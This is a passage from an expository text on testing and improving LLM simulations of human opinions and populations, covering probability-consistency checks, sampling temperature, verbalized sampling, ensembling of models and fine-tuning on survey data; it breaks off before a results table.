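Some errors can be detected from the model's answers alone. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of people in a town's suburbs and 60% in its centre own a car. The figure for the whole town then has to lie between 60% and 70%, whatever the size of the two groups. If the model separately estimates 80% for the whole town, at least one of its three figures is wrong.

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) applied this test to opinions on how harmful various claims are. They asked models to answer as men, as women and as an average person. With Mistral-Large, the average person's opinion fell outside the range between men's and women's opinions on every divisive topic, however they worded the request.

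They also tested whether opinions stay stable when a developer updates a model, and whether men and women differ where prior research gives reason to expect it. Even ratings of harmless statements such as "A circle is round" changed between versions of GPT-3.5. None of the models passed all the tests, but they were all released in 2024 or earlier.

A stricter test checks whether the direct estimate equals the average of the group estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population, as the law of total probability requires. For the town with the cars, that average is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 60%, or 67%. A direct estimate of 62% would pass the range test but fail this one.

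*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) split populations into two groups, then repeatedly split each group in two. At every level, it asked frontier models about each group and combined the answers into an estimate for the whole population. This estimate often changed with how finely the population was divided. Estimates built from small groups were often closer to real human data than direct estimates for the whole population, a pattern the paper calls the macro fallacy. The models apparently had information about the groups that they did not use when asked about the whole population.

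Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the same law on events with an unknown cause. In one example, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source was right in the past. Separate prompts ask for the chance that the plant closes, the chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careful or careless. The correct values are 31%, 26%, 11% and 37%, and they fit together:

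0.26 × 11% + 0.74 × 37% ≈ 31%

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly coherent. Their direct answers differed from the weighted sums of their other answers by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Five other models had larger gaps. Potash asked some questions in three different wordings to find out whether a gap was random or lasting. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial gaps that persisted across the wordings, so asking again and averaging the answers wouldn't remove them. GLM 5.3's gaps were as large as Gemini's on average but mostly changed with the wording, so averaging should help.

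Direct answers with large gaps were also less accurate, with 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with small gaps. This is partly unavoidable, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but the gap alone doesn't show which one.

Potash's test gave different results from those of Wolf and colleagues. The weighted sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. This may be because the models also had to estimate the weights, such as the chance that a source is careful, and could get those wrong. For a real population, the weights can come from a census. Dividing a question into groups therefore seems more promising when the group sizes are known.

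Checking estimates against the law of total probability can expose contradictions between them, but it can't detect an error they all share, so coherent estimates can still be unrealistic. For example, a model would pass if it estimated 100% car ownership in the suburbs, the centre and the whole town, or if it estimated 5% for all three.

### Two test sequences

When real data on the target exist, a user can test a simulation in this order:

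1. Set aside real answers that played no part in choosing the model or the prompt. Split them into random halves and calculate the human floor for every test below.
2. Compare the mean, the ratio of standard deviations and the whole distribution, both overall and within each group that matters.
3. Count the simulated cases beyond a real quantile, with enough draws for about 100 cases.
4. Compare the correlations between questions and the direction of the differences between groups, then ask the same simulated people again.
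5. Run the pooled baseline and a simple statistical model through the same tests.
6. Carry out the intended analysis on the real and simulated data, and check whether it leads to the same decision.

When the target is unknown, as with the future, the sequence has to rely more on consistency and on similar cases:

1. Check that direct estimates lie within the range of the group estimates and equal their weighted sum.
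2. Reword the questions, run them again and try another model. Results that change a great deal are unreliable, though stable ones may still be wrong.
3. Compare the generated futures with the model's own probabilities. If it gives each of 500 events a 2% chance, the futures should contain ten of them on average.
4. Apply the same procedure to past questions that were settled after the model's training data end. Events with a stated chance of 20% should have happened about a fifth of the time.
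5. Record the new forecasts before the outcomes are known, as Bafna and colleagues did, and score them later.

The last two steps need many forecasts. If 100 independent events each have a true chance of 20%, usually between 12 and 28 of them will happen, so a single year, surprising or not, is weak evidence about the method.

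## Sampling and prompting for spread

When a simulation has too little spread, the easiest thing to change is how the program prompts the model and samples its answers, because this needs no training. Sampling at a temperature of 1, instead of always taking the most likely answer, restores all the variety in the model's probabilities. Drawing more answers doesn't add variety beyond that. If post-training has cut a minority answer from 10% to 2%, a million draws will contain about 20,000 such answers instead of 100,000.

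### What a higher temperature can undo

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so it can reverse sharpening, but only if the sharpening was uniform. The table uses the three answers from the decoding and reward examples:

| Probabilities | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Uniformly sharpened | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
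| Uniformly sharpened, then temperature 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After reward training | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| After reward training, then temperature 2 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| After reward training, then temperature 2.9 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

If training sharpens the probabilities uniformly by squaring them, sampling at a temperature of 2 reverses this by taking their square roots. The reward training instead raised only the first answer's probability and left the second answer three times as likely as the third. Any temperature above 1 shrinks that ratio, so the temperature that corrects the first answer's share makes the third answer too common. Even when the sharpening is uniform, the user has to find out how strong it was, and several frontier models accept only a temperature of 1.

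Temperature also never changes which answer is most likely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. The model gave heads a probability of 68%, and no temperature can bring that below 50%. In their experiments, the best training-free method removed only 19% of the error.

Even when the ranking is right, the required temperature may be higher than the provider allows. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17 for the score gaps of 14 mentioned earlier, but the provider's maximum was 2.

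### Flattening tokens is not flattening answers

Programs apply temperature to each token, not to whole answers, and these two methods can have opposite effects. Suppose a model has to name a city. It starts with "Boston" with probability 0.4 and "New" with probability 0.6, and after "New" it is equally likely to continue with "York" or "Orleans".

| Setting | Boston | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|
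| Temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Temperature 2 on whole answers | 36.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Temperature 2 on each token | 44.9% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Boston is already the most common answer, and the higher temperature makes it more common still because it evens out the choice between "Boston" and "New", even though "New" leads to two cities.

A higher temperature also produces more invalid tokens, and these add up in long answers. If the chance that a token is invalid rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of 100-token answers with no invalid tokens falls from 90% to 37%.

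Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that a model that reasons before it answers may settle on a value during the reasoning, so flattening the final token's distribution changes little. They asked models for random digits and for draws from a normal distribution, and no temperature up to 10 gave results consistent with the target distribution. At the highest temperatures, many answers were unreadable or contained enormous numbers.

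### Testing random draws on 448 problems

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) used 448 problems to measure how well models sample from known distributions at the default temperature of 1. Some problems name the distribution, for example by asking for a random sample from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18. Others describe a situation, show a short program that uses random numbers, or ask for a random shuffle of up to five items. In one problem, an engineer inspects six components, each with a 3% to 6% chance of failing, and the model has to give a possible number of failures.

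Each model answered every problem 100 times in separate requests, with reasoning switched off. The researchers compared these answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. A model failed a problem only if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets was above about 0.22, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. This is a lenient test. In the inspection problem, the true number of failures is zero 76% of the time, so a model that always answered zero would have a distance of 0.24 and only just fail. An ordinary random number generator passed every problem.

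| Model | Passed with 10 answers | Passed with 20 answers | Passed with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 89% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 74% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 68% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 80% | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 63% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 34% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 55% | 17% | 3% |

No model passed 40% of the problems in this standard setting. Larger models weren't reliably better, as the two Qwen3.5 models show. Most of the failures didn't show up in small samples, so a user who looks at ten answers may see nothing wrong. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling problems, even though the test checked only which item came first.

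The wording of some problems may have lowered the scores. One problem shows a program that simulates two data packets and asks for "one possible output". A model that gives the most likely output every time has followed that instruction. But the models also did badly when a problem explicitly asked for a random sample.

Abaskohi and colleagues then varied the settings on the problems based on text and code. Nemotron's pass rate rose from 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to 34% at 1 and 40% at 1.2. A small model, Ministral 3 3B, levelled off at 19%. Another measure of the distance from the true distribution got worse as the temperature rose, which suggests that some of the added variety did not match that distribution.

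Reasoning raised the pass rates of three models by one to four percentage points and left a fourth, Qwen3.5 35B, unchanged at 3%. Qwen's reasoning contained a much wider range of numbers than its final answers. In samples of 20, the numbers from its reasoning passed 47% of the problems, compared with 17% for its final answers. For Nemotron and DeepSeek, the numbers from the reasoning did worse than the final answers.

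Asking for several values at once made a bigger difference:

| Model | One value per request | Lists of 10 | Lists of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 35% | 52% | 41% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 16% | 31% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6% | 24% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 4% | 1% |

These gains may be partly an artefact. The test assumes independent draws, but when a model generates a list, each value can depend on the earlier ones, which lets the model avoid repeats. Ten evenly spaced values pass the test more easily than ten random ones.

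The newest models in the benchmark date from early 2026. Gu and colleagues report a simpler test that includes a later one, Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 1,024 separate requests, they asked models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If a model did this, an attacker who always targeted the same server would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who targeted the server the model inspected least could succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

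### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

As mentioned earlier, a model can describe a distribution well and still draw from it badly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They compared several ways for a model to express how a group, such as Democrats, would answer a survey question. The model could state the percentages, write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, or choose one answer, in which case the researchers read off its token probabilities. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match:

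| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, adjusted by temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

All three models' unadjusted token probabilities did worse than giving every answer the same probability, which would have scored 0.36. Adjusting the temperature halved the error for GPT-4 but barely reduced it for Llama. Across five models, the error was 9% to 44% larger when the models generated sequences of answers than when they stated percentages. Some of that gap comes from the sequences being short, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

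*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows a much wider gap when the prompt gives the distribution. Over five such tasks, GPT-4o's draws had an average error of 0.52, while its descriptions had an error of 0.03. Adding feedback, examples or step-by-step reasoning never brought the error of the draws below 0.43. Reasoning fails here because the model still has to come up with a random number along the way. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of cases when the researchers asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of cases after they ruled out 42.

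According to *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models come closer to human distributions when they describe them than when they simulate individuals, but models trained on data about human behaviour tend to do better when simulating. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second among the tested models at simulating and last at describing.

### Moving the draw outside the model

If the model's stated probabilities are good, a program can draw from them with a random number generator. One request to the model is enough for any number of draws, and their spread matches the stated probabilities however concentrated the model's token probabilities are. Meister and colleagues suggested this in a footnote and noted that existing simulations of people did not work this way.

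The method needs a list of possible answers, which nobody can write out for stories or life histories. It also describes the population as a whole, without individual respondents. To get individual respondents, a user has to ask for probabilities separately for each persona, and the answers may then be less accurate.

A program can instead put a random number into the prompt and let the model convert it into an answer. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded the result down to 4, and chose the colour at that position, counting from zero. With a new random number in each request, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters produced random digits that passed a statistical test. Drawing from a normal distribution required a model with at least 8 billion parameters. More complicated conversions can still fail.

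Gu and colleagues found that "random" results can repeat across requests even when the model writes and runs code to generate them. A program computes its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. Each request ran the code in a fresh environment, which apparently started from the same seed every time. Telling the model to take the seed from the current time solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Requests sent at almost the same moment could still produce too many of the same numbers.

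Researchers have also tried using the model itself as the source of randomness. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model writes a random-looking string, then converts it into an answer by a fixed rule. The paper reports nearly ideal results for highly capable models. But *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", which skewed the draws. It proposes comparing two strings to reduce the bias. A number from a real random number generator avoids the problem, so these methods make sense only where a user can't supply one.

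### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling brings descriptions to open-ended tasks, where nobody can list every answer. Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that post-training pushes a model towards the most typical response to each prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke about coffee, that is the most typical joke. If it asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, which may resemble what the base model would have produced. The method works as follows:

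1. The prompt asks for a small number of responses, usually five, each with a probability. It tells the model to sample either from the full distribution or from its tails, for example only responses with a probability below 10%.
2. The model writes all five responses and their probabilities in one reply.
3. A program repeats the request until it has enough. For 30 stories, it sends six requests, because quality drops if the model has to write too many at once.
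4. If the task needs only one response, such as the next line in a conversation, the program draws one of the candidates, either with equal chances or according to the stated probabilities.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and users could combine the method with a higher temperature. Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, kept about 67% of its base model's diversity on poems with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct requests.

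Other tests came closer to simulation. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being urged to donate to charity. Verbalized sampling made the distribution of donations more like that of real participants, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on such conversations. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for American states, the average over ten tries was close to how often each state appears in a large body of web text, whereas direct requests mostly produced California and Texas. A pollster would need a different standard, because how often people write about a state doesn't measure how many people live there.

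Later work questions how much the probabilities contribute. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers in one response. With GPT-4o and 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78%. Moving the instructions from the system prompt to the user's message raised its coverage to 87%. With Llama 8B, the same change raised coverage from 89% to 94%, slightly above the plain request's 92%, so the position of the instructions mattered about as much as the method.

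Zhang and colleagues' human ratings are also inconclusive. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with plain lists and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For poems and stories, plain lists added little variety over direct requests, and verbalized sampling did clearly better. Verbalized sampling also produced better training data than plain lists. Models trained on 1,000 synthetic maths questions solved an average of 36.1% of test problems when the questions came from verbalized sampling, compared with 34.3% for plain lists and 30.6% for direct requests.

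The probabilities matter more for simulation than these tests suggest. Suppose a reply contains three answers with stated probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Counting each answer once gives the rarest a weight of 33% instead of 10%. The option to sample from the tails overweights rare answers even more, which helps with brainstorming but would fill a simulated town with unusual people. *Hearsay or Fact* (2026) points out that the method's evidence on calibration is thin. Zhang and colleagues mainly evaluated diversity, and checked the stated probabilities in an appendix, using closed sets of answers such as countries and programming languages.

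### Long lists and base models

Values generated as a list have their own patterns. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 random values in one reply, the models often returned the wrong number of values, and some lists repeated the same values every ten places. The first value in each list was also far from random. A histogram of the whole list can still look right. Shuffling the list removes the order, but taking only the first few values gives a biased sample.

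A base model avoids much of the concentration that post-training causes. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit with reasoning switched off, it put 66% of the probability on a single digit. Its base version gave each digit between 5% and 14%. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, three small base models had an average error of about 0.2 when sampling from stated distributions, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for the versions trained to follow instructions. Abaskohi and colleagues also found that the base version of Qwen3.5 2B did better, passing 16.6% of the text and code problems, compared with 13.3% for the post-trained version.

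These are still poor results for a random number generator. Base models sometimes produce values that the distribution doesn't allow, and they need prompts that read like the start of a document instead of an instruction. Users of closed models usually can't access a base version.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tests a compromise for open models, restoring some layers of a post-trained model to their state before post-training. In three model families, this made correct answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping most answers correct, and combining it with verbalized sampling worked better than verbalized sampling alone.

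### Varied answers can still be wrong

None of these methods checks whether the variety matches the world. Abaskohi and colleagues compared seven models' scores with their results on NoveltyBench, which counts how many distinct responses a model gives. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct responses but had the lowest pass rate on the random draws. Across the seven models, the two measures were slightly negatively correlated.

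A model's answers can also be stable but inaccurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely a traveller would be to choose each of 300 American airports. For flights from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B named 19 destinations in one reply and 32 over 20 replies, and its top-ranked destinations soon stopped changing. But other models ranked different destinations highest. Even within the Llama family, switching to a model of a different size changed the distribution more than changing the traveller or the season did. At most one of these distributions can be right, and repeating the question won't reveal which.

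### Draws that ought to depend on one another

Drawing each answer separately also loses the links between answers, as happened with the people who drove to work but owned no car. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared whole sets of answers from six models with those of real respondents in two surveys of Americans. It found that matching the spread of each answer doesn't reproduce the combinations that real people give. The study didn't test verbalized sampling or random seeds, but neither method adds links between separate requests.

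The same holds for events with a shared cause, such as the bad news that made many traders sell on the same day. To link their decisions, a program can first draw whether there is bad news, add the result to the prompt, and then ask the model how likely the traders are to sell. The same procedure works for a survey but takes more requests. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many for a model to give reliable probabilities for them all, so the program has to ask for a new probability after every draw for every simulated person. The model then determines how strongly the answers are linked, and it may exaggerate the links, as happened when simulated respondents answered questions on unrelated political issues.

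## Combining several models, prompts or personas

Samples from one model can't be more varied than its probabilities allow, so users often combine several models or prompt one model in several ways. The usual methods are averaging and pooling. People call both ensembling, but they have opposite effects on spread. Averaging merges the outputs into one answer. Pooling keeps every output in one collection.

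### Averaging narrows and pooling widens

Suppose two models estimate how many hours a month people in a town spend outdoors. One model's answers centre on 40 and the other's on 60, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5. A program can combine them in three ways:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Share between 45 and 55 | Share above 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool draws from both models | 50 | 11.2 | 16% | 8% |
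| Average the two values at each percentile | 50 | 5 | 68% | 0.1% |
| Average one independent draw from each | 50 | 3.5 | 84% | 0.001% |

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, give the variance of a pool in which model *i* has weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, mean *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> and variance *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>²:

Var(pool) = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>² + Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> (*μ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *μ*)²

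Here *μ* is the mean of the whole pool. This is the law of total variance again, with models in place of groups. In the example, the variance within the models is 25 and the variance between their means is 100, for a total of 125. Averaging two independent draws, one from each model, gives a variance of only (25 + 25)/4, or 12.5.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) argues that whether to pool predictions or average their percentiles depends on why the models disagree. Pooling treats each prediction as a real possibility and keeps the differences, while averaging percentiles treats the predictions as noisy versions of one true distribution and cancels the differences out. Averaging is enough for someone who only wants the town's mean, but someone who wants a population of residents needs to keep individual draws.

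For yes-or-no answers, majority voting is the equivalent of averaging. If each of five independent draws has a 70% chance of being yes, the majority is yes 84% of the time, the same as one draw at a temperature of 0.5. With 25 draws, it is yes 98% of the time. If each simulated respondent gives the majority answer of many draws, nearly all of them will therefore say yes, which is the problem that sampling was meant to solve.

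Averaging predicted futures has the same effect. In the earlier example of an economy with good and bad years, the average of many sampled paths grows by about 2% every year and never has a downturn.

### Pooling can add the wrong variety

Pooled draws can also vary too much. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that, under fairly general conditions, pooling different forecasts that each have the right spread produces a forecast that is too spread out. It also suggests that pooling often works anyway because individual forecasts tend to be too narrow. Shandross and colleagues describe both cases in disease forecasting. For short-term forecasts, simple pools tend to give ranges that are too wide. For longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where individual models were more overconfident, a trimmed pool did best.

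A distribution can have the right amount of spread but the wrong shape, as in the neighbourhood survey with its two camps. In the table, 16% of the pool falls between 45 and 55, whereas a normal population with the same mean and standard deviation would have 35% in that range.

Pooling models can also create correlations between answers that don't exist in any of the individual models. Suppose one model answers yes to each of two unrelated questions 30% of the time, and another answers yes to each 70% of the time. Within each model, the answers are independent. But if half the simulated respondents come from each model, the two answers have a correlation of 0.16, because a respondent who answers yes to one question is more likely to come from the second model, and so to answer yes to the other. Switching models at random between questions removes this false correlation, but it can also weaken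 real ones unless each model is given the respondent's earlier answers.

### Shared errors limit what averaging can do

If *K* estimates each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, then

Var(average) = *σ*² (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*)

Only the second term shrinks as the number of estimates grows. With five models and a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84*σ*², which cuts the standard deviation by about 8%.

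| Correlation between estimates | 5 estimates | 25 estimates | Unlimited estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20*σ*² | 0.04*σ*² | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.52*σ*² | 0.42*σ*² | 0.40*σ*² |
| 0.8 | 0.84*σ*² | 0.81*σ*² | 0.80*σ*² |

A bias that all the models share doesn't appear in this formula, and averaging leaves it unchanged.

A correlation near 0.8 is plausible. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of yes. However, part of this correlation comes from chance in the events themselves rather than shared mistakes, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. When an event with a true chance of 50% happens, for example, every good forecaster has an error of about −0.5.

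Questions with a labelled answer avoid some of this difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The effective number of independent votes is *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*), where *K* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation, which gives 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

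Other panels also provide far less evidence than their size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges overlapped so much that the panel counted as about 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6, though the panel still did better than any of its members.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether drawing and combining more answers makes models more accurate. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models and combined them by majority vote, by stated confidence and by three other rules. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. No rule consistently beat a single answer, even with 25 times the computing power.

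Majority voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on factual questions from 74% to 80%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 52% to 28%. Each test had 100 questions or fewer, so the gain could be due to chance, but the loss is too large for that. Voting can have either effect because it selects the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of 25 independent draws is right 85% of the time, but this falls to 15% if the model has a 40% chance.

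Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models random strings of 32 characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. The questions had no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain, with correlations of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't be the only cause of agreement, so the models must also have similar answering habits.

Choosing more accurate models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

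### Different models, similar answers

For a population or a set of stories, the more important question is whether several models produce a wider range of answers than one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and report in detail on 25, each of which answered every request 50 times. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with identical responses scoring 1. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models. The researchers warn that combining models may therefore add little real diversity.

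Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a proper comparison. The original study compared them with the similarity between responses to different requests, which is naturally close to zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the original study's threshold for strong similarity. But pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the higher baseline accounts for only part of the effect.

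Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. Pooling the 43 models therefore left one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

That still doesn't prove under-dispersion, because people might choose the river just as often. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers for three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

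### Why the median of many guesses is a different case

Averaging does work well for some numerical estimates. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, drew 30 guesses for each question and took the median. The table shows the average error as a multiple of the true value:

| Source | Median of the guesses | Most common guess | Mean of the guesses | Greedy decoding |
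|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |

The median was also the best or joint best method for forecasting both 2024 figures, such as Ford's vehicle sales, and state results in that year's American presidential election. It helped less consistently with the 2025 German election.

One likely reason is that a few absurd guesses barely affect a median. The guesses 40, 50, 60, 70 and 10,000 have a median of 60 and a mean of 2,044. But Chuang and colleagues found no consistent link between the gain and the skew or variance of the guesses, so the explanation remains uncertain. The median also can't remove a bias that the guesses share, and the American election forecasts still favoured the Democrats.

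These results are consistent with the failures of majority voting. Errors in numerical guesses can partly cancel when some guesses are too high and others too low, but wrong yes answers to the same question don't offset each other.

They also have no bearing on whether a simulated population has realistic spread. A measuring cup holds a fixed number of marbles, so any spread in the guesses is error, but the hours people spend outdoors really do vary. The more the median reduces error in the marble guesses, the more real variation it would remove from a population. For example, if a program gave each simulated resident the median of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution, the residents would have only about 5% of the variance of single draws.

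### Varying the prompt or the persona

Users with access to only one model can still vary their prompts. A proposal called "opinion fuzzing" goes further by using a program to put the same question to several models, in several wordings and from several simulated points of view, and then examine the range of answers as well as their average. This is a good way to test how sensitive the answers are to these choices. If the estimated chance of an event moves from 40% to 90% when the wording changes, the user knows not to rely on any single reply.

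The range of answers depends on what the user chose to vary. If a program asks five simulated perspectives equally often, and one of them represents a view that 2% of the public holds, that view makes up 20% of the answers. Adding another unusual persona widens the range without adding any information about the public.

Varying the prompt may also add less than it seems to. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so changing the prompt helped less than changing the family. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tried to imitate individual experts by giving models their writing and doctoral dissertations, but the resulting answers differed much less than answers from different providers' models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling or original metaphors made responses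 less similar, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Personas are more useful when real data determine how much each one counts. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) had a model write up to 300 varied personas for a survey and answer its questions as each of them. They then used a regression to choose a small group of personas and weight each one so that their combined answers matched the real results on most of the questions. They tested the weighted group on the remaining questions.

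On one American survey about science, fitting weights to the personas instead of counting them equally reduced the mean squared error from 0.0332 to 0.0087, which means the typical error per answer option fell from about 18 percentage points to about 9. Across 14 surveys, these personas had about half the squared error of personas based on census data, even though Wang and colleagues fitted weights for both.

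The method needs real answers from the target population, and the weights need not match the size of any real group. The tests compared answers one question at a time, so they don't show whether the weighted personas combine answers across questions as real people do. Bang and colleagues address that problem more directly by giving their simulated respondents lasting traits.

### What disagreement among models measures

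The evidence is mixed on whether the spread between models is a good estimate of how much people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed more about how to label texts that also divided human readers. Kohli found the same tendency, but it was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.30 between how much models and people disagreed on each item.

Models can disagree with one another too little or too much compared with people. Kohli's models shared more of their errors than people did. But in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models agreed much less than human coders did, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.57 for people. Researchers can use model disagreement to find questions worth putting to real people, but not to predict how the answers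 will split.

Disagreement among models is also a poor measure of uncertainty about events. If five models each give a flood a 20% chance, they agree completely, but nobody knows whether the flood will happen. Models may also disagree about whether a flood happened last year, although the answer is already settled. Mixing models can make a simulation's outcomes more varied, as it did in the markets where six different models traded together, but the frequency of each outcome then depends on which models the researcher chose.

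## Matching a known distribution

Sampling and ensembling depend on the probabilities that the models already have. If those probabilities are wrong for a particular population, the user needs real data about it. Fine-tuning trains the model on many real answers. Reweighting and remapping adjust a finished set of simulated answers to fit published totals, such as "60% yes". Rectification uses a small sample of real people to correct a single estimate, such as an average.

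### Fine-tuning on real answers

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They grouped respondents by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. Each training example contained a description of a group, a question with lettered options, and the letter that one member of the group chose. People in the same group disagree, so, as in pretraining, the model does best by giving each answer a probability equal to the share of the group that chose it.

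The researchers then read the probabilities of the letters directly, so temperature and truncation played no part. The table shows median collision ratios, where 1 means that two model answers match as often as two human answers do:

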